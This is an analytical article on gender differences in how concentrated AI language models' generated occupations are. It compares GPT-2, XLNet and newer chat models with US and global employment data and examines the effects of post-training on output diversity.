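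The jobs also changed. Writer and consultant were the two most common jobs for both female and male names from all five regions, usually followed by journalist. Waitress, the most common job for "the woman", wasn't in the top five for female names from any region. GPT-2 still produced nurse and receptionist more often for female names and mechanic more often for male names, but these differences were smaller and had little effect on how concentrated the jobs were.

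Kirk and colleagues suggest that part of this comes from how people use language. Many people practise Buddhism, but a writer who calls someone "the Buddhist man" usually has a reason to mention his religion, so the text is more likely to be about a monk. Something similar may apply to "the woman", since a sentence that identifies a worker only by gender probably describes a stranger or minor character, such as a waitress, while articles and online biographies tend to name writers and consultants.

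They thought that if a name alone triggers weaker associations, software that screens CVs may be less likely to treat applicants differently. But the explicit prompts produced much stronger associations, which they thought could spread misleading impressions of whole groups.

### The repeat with XLNet

Kirk and colleagues repeated the study with XLNet to check whether the result was specific to GPT-2. XLNet, then the second most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face, gave women an even narrower range of jobs than GPT-2 did.

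| Rank | Women | Share | Men | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maid | 27% | Carpenter | 11% |
| 2 | Waitress | 14% | Mechanic | 7% |
| 3 | Prostitute | 5% | Maid | 5% |
| 4 | Servant | 4% | Waiter | 5% |
| 5 | Nurse | 4% | Taxi driver | 4% |
| | Top-5 share | 54% | Top-5 share | 32% |

"Maid" alone accounted for more than a quarter of the outputs for women. Six jobs covered half of those outputs and 23 covered 90%. For men, it took nine jobs to cover half and 30 to cover 90%.

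The XLNet figures are less reliable than those for GPT-2, because XLNet often left the job blank and a much larger share of its sentences contained no job title. Kirk and colleagues thought the empty outputs made the concentration more extreme. Still, both models gave women fewer jobs than men despite being trained differently, so the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of one model.

The Gini coefficients are harder to interpret.

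| Change to the prompt | XLNet, men | XLNet, women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | 0.899 |
| Ethnicity added | 0.925 | 0.936 |
| Religion added | 0.912 | 0.922 |
| Sexuality added | 0.929 | 0.950 |
| Politics added | 0.909 | 0.928 |

Women have the higher coefficient in every row, as they did with GPT-2, but the men's and women's ranges now overlap. The women's coefficient with no added characteristic (0.899) is lower than the men's coefficient in every other row, and adding a characteristic changes the men's coefficient more than switching from men to women does.

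The Gini coefficients also rank the two models in the wrong order for anyone interested in how much a few jobs dominate. XLNet is clearly more concentrated than GPT-2 by top-5 share for both genders, but its Gini coefficients for the base prompts are lower, at 0.899 against 0.951 for women and 0.825 against 0.933 for men.

XLNet's Gini coefficient is most likely lower because its list of job titles is shorter. XLNet produced fewer usable sentences and probably fewer rare titles, and having fewer rare titles lowers the coefficient. The same effect may explain why the coefficient for men rises from 0.825 to over 0.9 when the prompt includes another characteristic. For example, there were five times as many sentences about men with a stated religion as about men in the base case. If the coefficient for religion pools all of those sentences, its list would contain many more rare titles.

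### How Kirk and colleagues interpreted the results

GPT-2 gave both women and men jobs that look stereotyped. Over 90% of the outputs with "prostitute" were for women, and over 90% of those with "software engineer" were for men. Only writer, reporter and sales representative were close to evenly split.

Kirk and colleagues pointed out that these associations reflect the actual workforce, in which most secretaries, receptionists and maids are women and most mechanics, plumbers and carpenters are men. They thought the main problem was that GPT-2 gave women jobs from a small set much more often than US employment data would predict. They considered this a different kind of bias from the one that research on algorithmic fairness usually discusses, and thought it could reinforce the idea that only certain jobs suit women.

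Kirk and colleagues note that "waitress" refers to a woman, so it fits a sentence about a woman better than a neutral title does. This may explain part of its high share for women. But a gendered title doesn't guarantee a high share, since "waiter" reached only 4% for men.

They mainly attribute the narrower range to the training text. They cite *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018), which searched OntoNotes for more than 900 job titles. OntoNotes is a collection of news, web pages and other text that researchers use to train language software. Across genres, references to men were more than twice as likely to contain a job title as references to women. Men also made up over 80% of the people referred to with a gendered pronoun.

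If GPT-2's training text was similar, it contained far fewer examples of women with jobs. That could make the model's outputs for women less varied, because few of those examples would show a woman in an uncommon occupation. But the link is indirect, because the prompt already calls for a job. The explanation depends on how varied the jobs are when a text does give a woman one, which Zhao and colleagues didn't measure. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI hasn't released the set, so researchers can't check the explanation against the original text.

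Kirk and colleagues listed several limits in their study. Their employment data covered only the United States, had no breakdown by religion, sexuality or politics, and left out informal work. They therefore had no real figure to compare with how often "prostitute" appeared in the outputs. That count may also be inflated if people often use the word as an insult. They used a single sentence template to keep the outputs comparable, and changed the decoding settings only in a small additional test.

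They also compared only women and men. In a preliminary test, they replaced "woman" with "womxn", a spelling that some feminists use to include transgender women and non-binary people. GPT-2 either returned stereotyped answers such as "drag queen" and "feminist" or completed the sentence as if the word did not refer to a person, as in "The womxn works as a battery".

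## How do the shares compare with real employment?

GPT-2's job outputs were far more concentrated than real employment in the United States. In 2025 the five most common occupations accounted for 14.7% of working women and 14.4% of working men, while GPT-2's top-5 shares were 41% for women and 24% for men. Part of that gap comes from how official statisticians divide work into occupations. With a different division, men's real employment can be more concentrated than GPT-2's outputs for men.

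### How concentrated US employment is

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by occupation, sex, and age* is one of a set of tables from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households. For each of several hundred detailed occupations, the tables give the number of workers and the percentage who are women. A top-k share for women has to be calculated from these two figures. For example, 87.3% of the 3,528,000 registered nurses in 2025 were women. That is about 3,080,000 women, or 4.0% of the 76,931,000 employed women.

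| Rank | Women | Share | Men | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registered nurse | 4.0% | Manager, all other | 3.9% |
| 2 | Elementary or middle school teacher | 3.6% | Truck driver | 3.8% |
| 3 | Manager, all other | 2.7% | Construction labourer | 2.6% |
| 4 | Cashier | 2.2% | Software developer | 2.1% |
| 5 | Customer service representative | 2.2% | Supervisor of retail sales workers | 1.9% |
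| | Top-5 share (before rounding) | 14.7% | Top-5 share (before rounding) | 14.4% |

"Manager, all other" is a leftover category for managers who don't fit a more specific title, such as financial manager or sales manager. The 2025 averages leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey, but one missing month should hardly affect the shares.

In real employment, women's jobs are somewhat more concentrated than men's, but the difference appears only further down the list of occupations and is much smaller than in GPT-2's outputs. The 20 most common occupations employ 37.4% of women and 33.8% of men. It takes 35 occupations to cover half of the women and 42 to cover half of the men. In GPT-2's outputs, it takes only 8 job titles for women and 16 for men.

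Kirk and colleagues cite a 2014 report by Sarah Jane Glynn in which the top 20 occupations employed 44.4% of women and 34.8% of men. That gap of 9.6 percentage points is wider than the 3.6 points in the 2025 figures, mostly because the women's share was higher.

Women may have spread into more occupations, but the official list has also changed. Secretaries and administrative assistants were one category in the 2019 tables and are four in the 2025 ones. Merging the four raises the women's top-20 share only to about 38%, so the split explains little of the fall. Other changes to the list, or differences in which workers Glynn counted, could explain more. The American Institute for Boys and Men, a research organisation, has compared men's and women's occupations over fifty years using one harmonised set of occupation codes, which avoids the problem of changing categories.

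### Broader categories raise the shares

A top-5 share goes up when the categories get broader, even if nobody changes jobs. The table shows the same 2025 workers under four sets of categories.

| Categories | Top-5 share, women | Top-5 share, men |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed occupations | 14.7% | 14.4% |
| Detailed occupations, with four kinds of teacher combined | 16.6% | 14.4% |
| 22 broad groups | 54.4% | 49.3% |
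| 5 major groups | 100% | 100% |

The second row matters because GPT-2 usually wrote only "teacher", a category the official tables don't have. Kirk and colleagues therefore added up four categories: postsecondary teachers, preschool and kindergarten teachers, elementary and middle school teachers, and special education teachers. Together these account for 5.5% of working women, which puts teaching ahead of nursing. Their list leaves out secondary school teachers, and including them would raise the women's top-5 share again, to 17.2%.

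In the third row, the largest group is office and administrative support for women (15.1%) and management for men (14.0%). Women's jobs look clearly more concentrated than men's when counted by these groups, where the gap is 5 points, but almost equally concentrated when counted by detailed occupation, where the gap is 0.3 points.

The Gini coefficient across the 22 groups is 0.48 for women and 0.41 for men. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-2's 0.951 and 0.933, which come from a much longer list of titles.

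### Do official codes lump women's jobs together?

Official categories could make women's work look more concentrated than it is by dividing it less finely than men's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics splits 7.9 million production workers, 28% of whom are women, into 63 occupations, including tire builders, upholsterers and furniture finishers. It splits 9.5 million education and library workers, 74% of whom are women, into only 12, one of which includes both elementary and middle school teachers.

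Such choices can change the ranking. If statisticians split registered nurses into two equal categories and did the same with elementary and middle school teachers, the women's top-5 share would fall from 14.7% to 11.1%. Women's jobs would then look less concentrated than men's.

But the occupation codes don't always lump women's jobs together more than men's. Office and administrative support, where 70.5% of workers are women, is split into more than 50 categories. Truck drivers, the largest occupation for men after the catch-all category for managers, are a single category of 3.6 million people, 92% of them men. Lumping probably explains some of the concentration in women's jobs, but measuring how much would require finer codes for both sexes.

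Kirk and colleagues raise a related problem, which they call a "coding" bias. Official employment figures leave out much of the work that women do at home or in the informal economy, and this may exaggerate how clustered women's jobs are. I expect the effect to depend on which kinds of omitted work one adds to the figures.

The women's top-1 share might well be higher in a survey that counted unpaid homemaking as a single occupation, and could be lower in one that listed many kinds of informal work separately.

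### How Kirk and colleagues matched the jobs

Kirk and colleagues compared GPT-2's outputs with the official tables for 2019, which had 567 categories. They chose 2019 over 2020 to avoid the effects of the pandemic. They took the 50 titles that GPT-2 returned most often and found an official counterpart for 44. The other six were clerk, technician, consultant, contractor, prostitute and translator. "Clerk" could have meant any of 25 official jobs in finance, law and hospitality. "Translator" had no entry in 2019, although the 2025 tables include one for interpreters and translators.

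Many of the 44 matches needed a further decision. "Waiter" and "waitress" share one official category, so the comparison assigns the women in that category to "waitress" and the men to "waiter". Maids, housekeepers and cleaners also share a category, so the comparison uses the average of GPT-2's figures for the three titles. "Manager" and "salesperson" are too general to match any detailed occupation, so they are matched to all management occupations and all sales occupations.

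Kirk and colleagues next rescaled the outputs, because GPT-2 had received equal numbers of prompts about women and men, whereas women made up 47% of real workers. They multiplied the women's figures by 0.47 ÷ 0.50 = 0.94 and the men's by 0.53 ÷ 0.50 = 1.06. If 6% of the women and 6% of the men in GPT-2's outputs were cooks, women would make up 47% of the cooks after rescaling, the same as their share of the workforce.

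Including ethnicity made eight groups, each with an eighth of the prompts. The multipliers ranged from 0.24 for Asian women to 3.3 for White men. The official data did not break workers down by gender and ethnicity together, so Kirk and colleagues assumed that women made up the same proportion of every ethnic group. That is only roughly true, since women are 51% of Black workers and 44% of Hispanic workers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025.

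Rescaling changes the gender split within a job, but it can't change a group's top-5 share, because it multiplies the group's figure for every job by the same number.

### Less segregated than real work, but more concentrated

GPT-2's gender split within each job was fairly close to the official data. Kirk and colleagues ranked the jobs by their share of women in both sources and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The tau was 0.628.

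GPT-2's errors usually made jobs less segregated by gender than they really were. On average, it overstated women's share by 8.7 percentage points in occupations where fewer than 25% of real workers were women, and understated it by 6.5 points where more than 75% were. Kirk and colleagues suggest that news and social media may write more often about exceptions, such as women who are plumbers, so that GPT-2 would see a disproportionate number of them in its training data. The pattern didn't hold for social workers and people who work as models, whom GPT-2 made women even more often than in reality.

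The top-5 shares gave the opposite result. The five most common official occupations covered 17% of women, against 41% in GPT-2's outputs. For men, Kirk and colleagues' text gives an official share of 10%, against 24% for GPT-2. But their table lists official shares of 4%, 4%, 2%, 2% and 2%, which add up to the 14% total it gives. The 10% is probably a mistake, since the 2025 share is 14.4%.

| | GPT-2 | Official data | Ratio |
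|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 17% | 2.4 |
| Men, using the figure in the text | 24% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Men, using the figure in the table | 24% | 14% | 1.7 |

If the 10% in Kirk and colleagues' text were correct, GPT-2 would exaggerate the concentration of men's and women's jobs by the same factor. With 14%, it exaggerates more for women, which fits their conclusion better. The ratios are approximate because the table gives each job's share only to the nearest percentage point.

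Top-5 shares can be close even when the jobs differ. Asian men had the smallest gap in the table, with a top-5 share of 27% in GPT-2's outputs and 21% in the official data. But GPT-2's most common job for them was waiter (9%), while their most common real job was software developer (11%), which wasn't in GPT-2's top five.

### Using the same categories on both sides

A fair comparison has to use the same job categories for the model's outputs and for real workers. Kirk and colleagues write that GPT-2 over-predicted how much women cluster in a few jobs even when they compared the same categories, but their table of top jobs doesn't seem to use the same categories throughout. Their matching list pairs "manager" with all management occupations, which employed 11% of working women and 14% of working men in 2025. In the table, only 3% of women and 4% of men are managers, close to the shares for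 the leftover category, "manager, all other".

Applying the paper's matching list to the 2025 employment figures gives a very different result. With management and sales as single categories and the four kinds of teacher combined, the top five categories cover about 32% of employed women and 31% of employed men. GPT-2's 41% for women is now only 1.3 times the real share, and its 24% for men is lower than the real share.

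That version is too favourable to GPT-2 because it understates the model's top-5 shares. Official management occupations include chief executives, construction managers and farmers, so GPT-2's outputs with those titles should also count towards management. Other titles that share an official category should be added together too. Averaging the figures for maid, housekeeper and cleaner may give a reasonable gender split, but a top-k share requires their sum, because the official category counts all three.

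Choosing the jobs first avoids some of these problems. The five jobs that made up 41% of GPT-2's outputs for women employed about 14% of working women in 2025. Waitresses account for much of the gap, with 14% of the outputs but only 1.6% of working women. The five jobs that made up 24% of the outputs for men employed about 8% of working men if "manager" means the leftover category, and 18% if it means all of management. Either way, GPT-2 overused its top five jobs. But this test's result depends on which jobs the model names as well as how concentrated its outputs are, so it can't replace a comparison of top-5 shares.

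Unmatched titles create a similar problem with the denominator. "Prostitute", one of the six unmatched titles, was 5% of GPT-2's outputs for Black women and counted towards their top-5 share of 44%. Dropping unmatched titles from the top five but not from the total would make GPT-2 look less concentrated, while dropping them from both could make it look more concentrated. For example, if 10% of the outputs for women had no official counterpart and none of those were in the top five, dropping them would raise the top-5 share for women from 41% to 46%.

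The effect is even larger for the employment data. The categories on Kirk and colleagues' matching list cover a little under half of US workers in 2025. If we left out the other workers, the top five categories would account for roughly 70% of both women and men, and GPT-2's outputs would seem much less concentrated than real employment. The simplest solution is to keep every output and every worker in the total and report how many had no match.

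### Generated roles and the global workforce

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the social roles invented by newer models with the jobs of workers worldwide. Eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families invented the roles for participants in simulated chatroom conversations. Llama 3.1 produced 5,300 roles, and each of the other models produced 1,100.

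A language model then sorted the roles into nine broad groups from the International Standard Classification of Occupations, and human annotators checked the classification. Bian and colleagues compared the results with the International Labour Organization's estimates of global employment in 2023.

| Occupational group | Global employment | Generated roles |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6% (DeepSeek Reasoner) to 62.2% (Llama 4) |
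| Managers | 3.5% | Up to 13.5% (Llama 4) |
| Clerical support workers | 4.9% | 15.4% (Llama 3.3) |
| Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers | 40.2% | 0.7% (DeepSeek Chat) to 6.4% (InstructGPT) |

Farm workers and people in elementary occupations (routine manual jobs such as cleaning and labouring) make up two-fifths of the world's workforce but hardly appear in the generated roles.

Bian and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training text. As a stand-in for that text, they used Google's collection of digitised books and counted how often example job titles from each group occurred in it. Professionals accounted for 52.2% of the mentions, managers for 13.6%, and farm and elementary workers for 1.7%. The generated roles are much closer to the mix of jobs in the books than to the workforce. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because books are only part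 of the training text.

These figures are better evidence of which jobs the models choose than of how concentrated the jobs are. The real workforce is also concentrated at this level of detail, with 40.2% of workers in the combined farm and elementary category. A model could make 62.2% of its characters professionals and still spread them over hundreds of job titles. The comparison doesn't separate women from men, so it can't be used to check the gap that Kirk and colleagues found.

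The comparison also depends on the country. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics tables for 2025, professional and related occupations employ 24.6% of US workers, and management occupations employ 12.8%. The US definition of professional work is broader because it includes technicians whom the international classification puts in a separate group. Even so, DeepSeek Reasoner's 26.6% looks far too high for the world but about right for the United States, while Llama 4's 62.2% is too high for either.

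## How concentrated are the job outputs of newer models?

Chat models tend to repeat a few jobs even more than GPT-2 did. GPT-2 usually gave women the narrower set of jobs, but in most of the comparisons below, men get it. The clearest case is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. When Wang and colleagues had it write profiles of people with common first names, it made 95.2% of the men engineers, while the most common job for women, teacher, went to 24.4% of them.

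### Profiles based on first names

Wang and colleagues had each model write five profiles for each of the 100 most popular male names and 100 most popular female names in the United States over the past century. This produced 500 profiles of men and 500 of women per model. They prompted the models for a 200-word description followed by a list of the person's attributes, beginning with occupation.

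The table uses the five most common jobs that Wang and colleagues published for each group. It shows the Herfindahl version of the effective number of jobs, given as a range where the unlisted jobs could change the result.

| Model | Top job, men | Top job, women | Top-5 share, men | Top-5 share, women | Effective jobs, men | Effective jobs, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Engineer, 95.2% | Teacher, 24.4% | 100% | 96.6% | 1.1 | 5.1 |
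| GPT-4o mini | Graphic designer, 47.6% | Graphic designer, 33.6% | 92.8% | 95.2% | 3.3–3.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Teacher, 54.6% | Teacher, 52.2% | 96.6% | 92.2% | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Command R+ | Financial analyst, 31.6% | Social worker, 26.8% | 80.4% | 63.2% | 5.5–6.0 | 7.6–9.2 |

All four models have a higher top-1 share for men, although the gap for Llama is small enough to be due to chance. The effective number of jobs is higher for women in every row.

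For GPT-4o mini, men's jobs are more concentrated by top-1 share, but women's are more concentrated by top-5 share. The two most common jobs cover 69.2% of men and 66.6% of women, while the three most common cover 83.0% of men and 85.4% of women (graphic designer, social worker and teacher). The Lorenz curves therefore cross, as those of models A and B did earlier. The gap in top-5 shares is only 2.4 percentage points, which could also be chance.

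GPT-2 also gave men slightly more concentrated jobs when the prompt contained a first name, but the newer models' shares are much higher. Even the lowest top-5 share in the table, 63.2%, is about twice GPT-2's figure for female names. The comparison is loose because Wang and colleagues asked for a whole profile instead of a short sentence and set the temperature to 0.7, which favours the most likely words.

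Claude's 95.2% top-1 share for men means that it put nearly all of them in engineering, but not necessarily in the same occupation. The prompt asked for a single word or number after each attribute, and every job in Claude's published lists is one word long, such as "engineer", "designer" or "specialist". The other models often wrote longer titles, such as "software engineer" or "freelance graphic designer". If Claude's male engineers were split evenly between four kinds of engineering, the men's top-1 share would be 23.8%, slightly below the women's.

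### Profiles based on a stated gender

Wang and colleagues ran the prompts that stated the person's gender 50 times for men and 50 times for women. These prompts are the closest match to the base prompts given to GPT-2, which produced a narrower set of jobs for women than for men.

| Model | Top job, men | Top job, women | Top-5 share, men | Top-5 share, women | Effective jobs, men | Effective jobs, women |
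|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Engineer, 100% | Engineer, 80% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Teacher, 54% | Environmental scientist, 44% | 100% | 92% | 2.6 | 3.5–3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Software engineer, 44% | Teacher, 54% | 98% | 94% | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Command R+ | Lawyer, 30% | CEO, 18% | 70% | 52% | 6.7–6.9 | 11–14 |

None of the models has GPT-2's pattern of more concentrated jobs for women than for men. The only figure that fits this pattern is Llama's top-1 share, which is higher for women. But Llama's two most common jobs cover 86% of men and 64% of women, so the men's jobs are more concentrated overall.

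With 50 profiles per group, chance can easily move a share of around 50% by 7 percentage points. Claude's top-1 gap is too large to attribute to chance, but most of the other gaps in this table, taken individually, could be due to it. The stronger evidence is that the effective number of jobs is higher for women in all eight comparisons across the two tables.

The difference between names and labels matters more for which jobs appear. With names, graphic designer, teacher and social worker were GPT-4o mini's three most common jobs for both sexes. With a stated gender, teachers rose from 21.6% to 54% of men and fell from 18.8% to 4% of women. Environmental scientist, which wasn't among the five most common jobs for female names, became the most common one for women. (Wang and colleagues' text gives the 54% as a result for names, but their tables show that it belongs to the prompts that stated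 the gender.)

The two samples also differ in that the named profiles combine 100 different prompts per sex, while the others repeat a single prompt. A model that always gave Jennifer one job and Linda another would look varied in the combined sample, even though its answer for each name never changed.

### Ethnicity, and what to do with refusals

The figures for ethnicity come from much smaller samples of names, with only ten per group (five male and five female) and five profiles per name. Wang and colleagues took the names from an analysis of New York City baby names, choosing those most specific to one group. That analysis scored each name using the formula for the Gini–Simpson index, so a name used by only one group would score 0.

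All four models made 72% to 82% of the people with the chosen White names Jewish, so those names seem to have been largely Jewish ones. Llama made 24% of these people rabbis, and Command R+ made 16%. These shares are weak evidence of the jobs the models would give White people in general.

Stating a person's ethnicity in the prompt, rather than implying it with a name, often made GPT-4o mini's outputs much more concentrated. Software engineers were 6% of people with Asian names but 92% of people described as Asian. For Black people, the share of community organisers rose from 26% to 64%, but for White people the top-1 share fell from 44% to 30%.

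Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all the prompts that described someone as White and all those that described a Black man. Wang and colleagues' list for Black people is therefore 50% refusals, 40% neurosurgeons and 10% engineers, with all the jobs assigned to Black women. Leaving out the refusals, with no change in the model, doubles the top-1 occupation share from 40% to 80%.

### More job titles in newer models

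The four models above date from 2024. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) tested 12 models, from GPT-3.5 to three sizes of GPT-5, along with three from the French company Mistral. They repeatedly asked each model for 20 "diverse user profiles" with eight attributes, including gender and occupation, and analysed 10,000 profiles per model.

The number of different job titles rose sharply in OpenAI's newest models. GPT-3.5 used 297 titles, GPT-4o used 334, GPT-5 used 1,384 and GPT-5 mini used 1,977. Mistral's three models used between 115 and 172.

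Some of this increase is probably just more detailed wording, since GPT-5 also produced 1,128 different descriptions of ethnicity, compared with 42 from GPT-3.5. A count of titles also doesn't show how evenly a model uses them.

Cao and colleagues also asked for diversity in the prompt, and a model that writes 20 profiles in one reply can easily avoid repeating a job within that list. They then removed duplicate profiles, which hides some repetition. They report 2,060 duplicates for Mistral Medium and only 3 for GPT-5. These choices make the outputs look less concentrated than they might be if someone asked for one profile at a time.

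A list of many different job titles can still cover a narrow range of work. In *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to suggest jobs for people from many combinations of groups. The resulting lists contain 14 titles for a white man, 14 for a white woman and 22 for a Black trans woman, but more than half of those 22 involved activism, diversity work or LGBTQ+ organisations, such as "diversity consultant" and "LGBTQ+ youth counselor". Counting titles misses this narrowness, and so do top-k shares and Gini coefficients, because they treat two similar titles as no more alike than "chef" and "chemist".

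Cao and colleagues reduced the problem by sorting the job titles into 18 broad categories. The models gave non-binary people the narrowest range of jobs. Mistral Medium put 57% of them in creative and design jobs, and its two most common categories covered 72%. GPT-5 mini put 41% of them in IT and software. An even spread would put 5.6% in each category.

Cao and colleagues mainly analysed how strongly gender was associated with occupation, and they didn't summarise whether women or men had the narrower set of jobs. The direct comparison of top-k shares between women and men therefore covers only Wang and colleagues' four models from 2024. The broader evidence on jobs by gender extends to GPT-5 and to Mistral models from 2025.

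### Half of the stories had a keeper

Hamilton and Mimno studied newer models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but they didn't break down the jobs by the character's gender. "Keeper" appeared as a profession in 48.1% of all the stories, or about 61% of those that mentioned any profession.

These figures differ slightly from a top-1 share of characters. When a story contained several professions, Hamilton and Mimno kept the one most common across the whole collection, so a story about a keeper and a baker counted only as a keeper story. The 48.1% is a fair measure of how often a keeper appears, but the method understates how often other jobs do.

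The repetition also seems to come as much from the plot as from the job. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, which makes a lighthouse keeper an obvious character. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". A high top-1 share can thus come from a story idea that the model repeats and have little to do with how the model represents work.

Nearly all of the common names, places and professions appeared in the stories of all four models, so switching to another company's model wouldn't necessarily bring more variety. Hamilton and Mimno chose small models to save money, but they report that large and small models from the same family write similar stories.

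### How post-training can narrow the outputs

A model that has only been through pretraining imitates many kinds of writing by many different people. Post-training then makes it produce answers that people or automated graders rate highly. It often has three stages:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers.
- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.
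- In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own answers, and training makes the ones with high scores more likely.

Each stage can reduce variety. If the example answers all come from a few sources, the model learns the patterns of those sources. DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers relative to preferred ones, even when the rejected answers are acceptable.

Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in frequency. A common version includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The distribution that best balances the score against the penalty is

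new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model is equally likely to write about a teacher or a plumber, and the grader scores the teacher's profile 0.2 points higher. If β is 0.1, teachers become e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as plumbers. The split between the two changes from 50–50 to about 88–12, even though the grader only slightly preferred teachers.

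In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the diversity of a model's outputs. They used OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes the training data and a copy of the model after every training stage. They generated 16 outputs for each prompt, converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the average distance between the outputs.

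The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks such as summarising, coding and creative writing. "Think" is the version that reasons before it answers, "Instruct" answers directly, and "RL-Zero" skips the first two stages.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
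| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The two full versions lost about two-thirds of their diversity, but at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues think the training data explain much of this. Think's training examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered some of the lost variety, so it is hard to separate the effect of the new data from the effect of training the model again.

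The training method can't be the whole explanation, because the same method had different effects in different versions. Earlier work had often attributed the drop to a particular training stage. For example, Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Peeperkorn and colleagues that found the steepest drop at DPO when models wrote narratives.

RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model's outputs much. Its stories were about as diverse as the original model's, but no better. A grading model preferred each model's stories about half the time. RL-Zero's training rewards didn't target creative writing, so they put little pressure on the stories to change.

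The grader preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, but their stories were less varied. The effective number of different stories in each set of 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. This measure is like the effective number of jobs, but it also accounts for how similar the outputs are. Think's wording became more varied even as its stories became more alike. A reader would notice the loss of variety only by comparing many stories.

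For tasks with a correct answer, some of the lost variety consists of mistakes, so losing it is an improvement. On one set of coding problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the drop in variety remained when they looked at correct outputs alone. A drop in the variety of occupations is much harder to justify this way. "Plumber" is as valid an answer as "teacher" when the prompt asks for a person's job, so a model doesn't become more accurate by dropping it.

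These tests didn't count jobs, so they support post-training as an explanation for concentrated job outputs but don't prove it. Hamilton and Mimno found a more direct link by searching OLMo 3's training data for the 11 words most typical of the generated stories, including "keeper", "lighthouse" and the name "Elias". At least one of these words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for RL.

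"Keeper" occurred 1,495 times per million words in the stories that the four models generated, compared with about 10 times in the post-training fiction and about 15 times in the pretraining fiction. Copying the most common job in the training stories therefore doesn't explain the result. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which were common in the training stories, and towards safe material such as lighthouses, but they haven't tested this.

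### Does post-training affect women and men differently?

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, also followed OLMo 3 through its training stages, but compared narratives about women and men. Each prompt gave the person one of 15 jobs, such as nurse, engineer or carpenter, and stated whether the person had a university degree. Because the prompts set the job, the results show how varied the stories were within a job but can't show how concentrated the model's own choice of jobs would be.

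Half of the 19,200 narratives came from prompts that also stated the person's gender. Like Karouzos and colleagues, Gadhia and colleagues measured diversity by the average distance in meaning between narratives. They reported the changes in standard deviations.

Before post-training, the model's narratives about women were more varied than those about men by 0.23 standard deviations. Each later version wrote more varied narratives about men than the original model did, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was only 0.27 after SFT, and there was no statistically significant increase after DPO and RL. These figures imply that by the end of training, narratives about men were more varied than those about women by at least a third of a standard deviation.

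The reversal didn't occur when the prompt left out the gender and the model chose it; in that case, post-training increased the variety of narratives about women and men by similar amounts. As with GPT-2's job outputs, the disadvantage for women appeared only when the prompt stated the gender.

Post-training also made the model more likely to make the person a woman. The odds were 2.3 times the original model's after SFT, 2.8 times after DPO and 3.1 times after RL. As with the lighthouse keepers, counting words in the training data would have been a poor way to predict the outputs, because the SFT data contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and most of its mentions of the 15 jobs referred to men.

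Gadhia and colleagues' finding that post-training increased variety seems to contradict the large losses that Karouzos and colleagues measured in the same family of models. The prompts may be responsible, because Gadhia and colleagues had the original model continue the opening of a narrative but instructed the later versions to cover the person's skills, background, aspirations, daily life and challenges. The original model also repeated itself much more within each narrative, which could have made its narratives resemble one another. It is therefore still unclear whether post-training makes stories about workers more or less varied overall. The difference between women and men is more trustworthy, because at each stage their prompts differed only in the stated gender.

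## Does a high concentration show that a model stereotypes?

A high concentration does not show that a model stereotypes. It shows that a few jobs dominate a group's outputs, but not which jobs they are or whether other groups get the same ones. Replacing "maid" with "surgeon" throughout XLNet's outputs would not change its concentration figures, provided "surgeon" did not already appear in the outputs.

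A gap in concentration between two groups is better evidence of stereotyping, because it means that the jobs depend on the group. Someone still has to look at the jobs to see whether they fit a stereotype.

### Three invented models

Suppose three models each describe 100 women and 100 men.

- The same-jobs model makes 60 nurses, 30 teachers and 10 clerks of each sex.
- The separate-jobs model gives women those same jobs, but makes the men 60 engineers, 30 drivers and 10 guards.
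- The varied model gives women ten jobs and men ten different ones, with ten people in each.

| Model | Top-1 share, each sex | Top-2 share, each sex | Gini, each sex's own jobs | Dissimilarity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same jobs | 60% | 90% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Separate jobs | 60% | 90% | 0.33 | 1 |
| Varied | 10% | 20% | 0 | 1 |

The same-jobs and separate-jobs models have identical concentration scores, even though a person's sex has no effect on their job in the first and completely determines the set of possible jobs in the second. The varied model is the least concentrated of the three, but you can still always tell a person's sex from their job.

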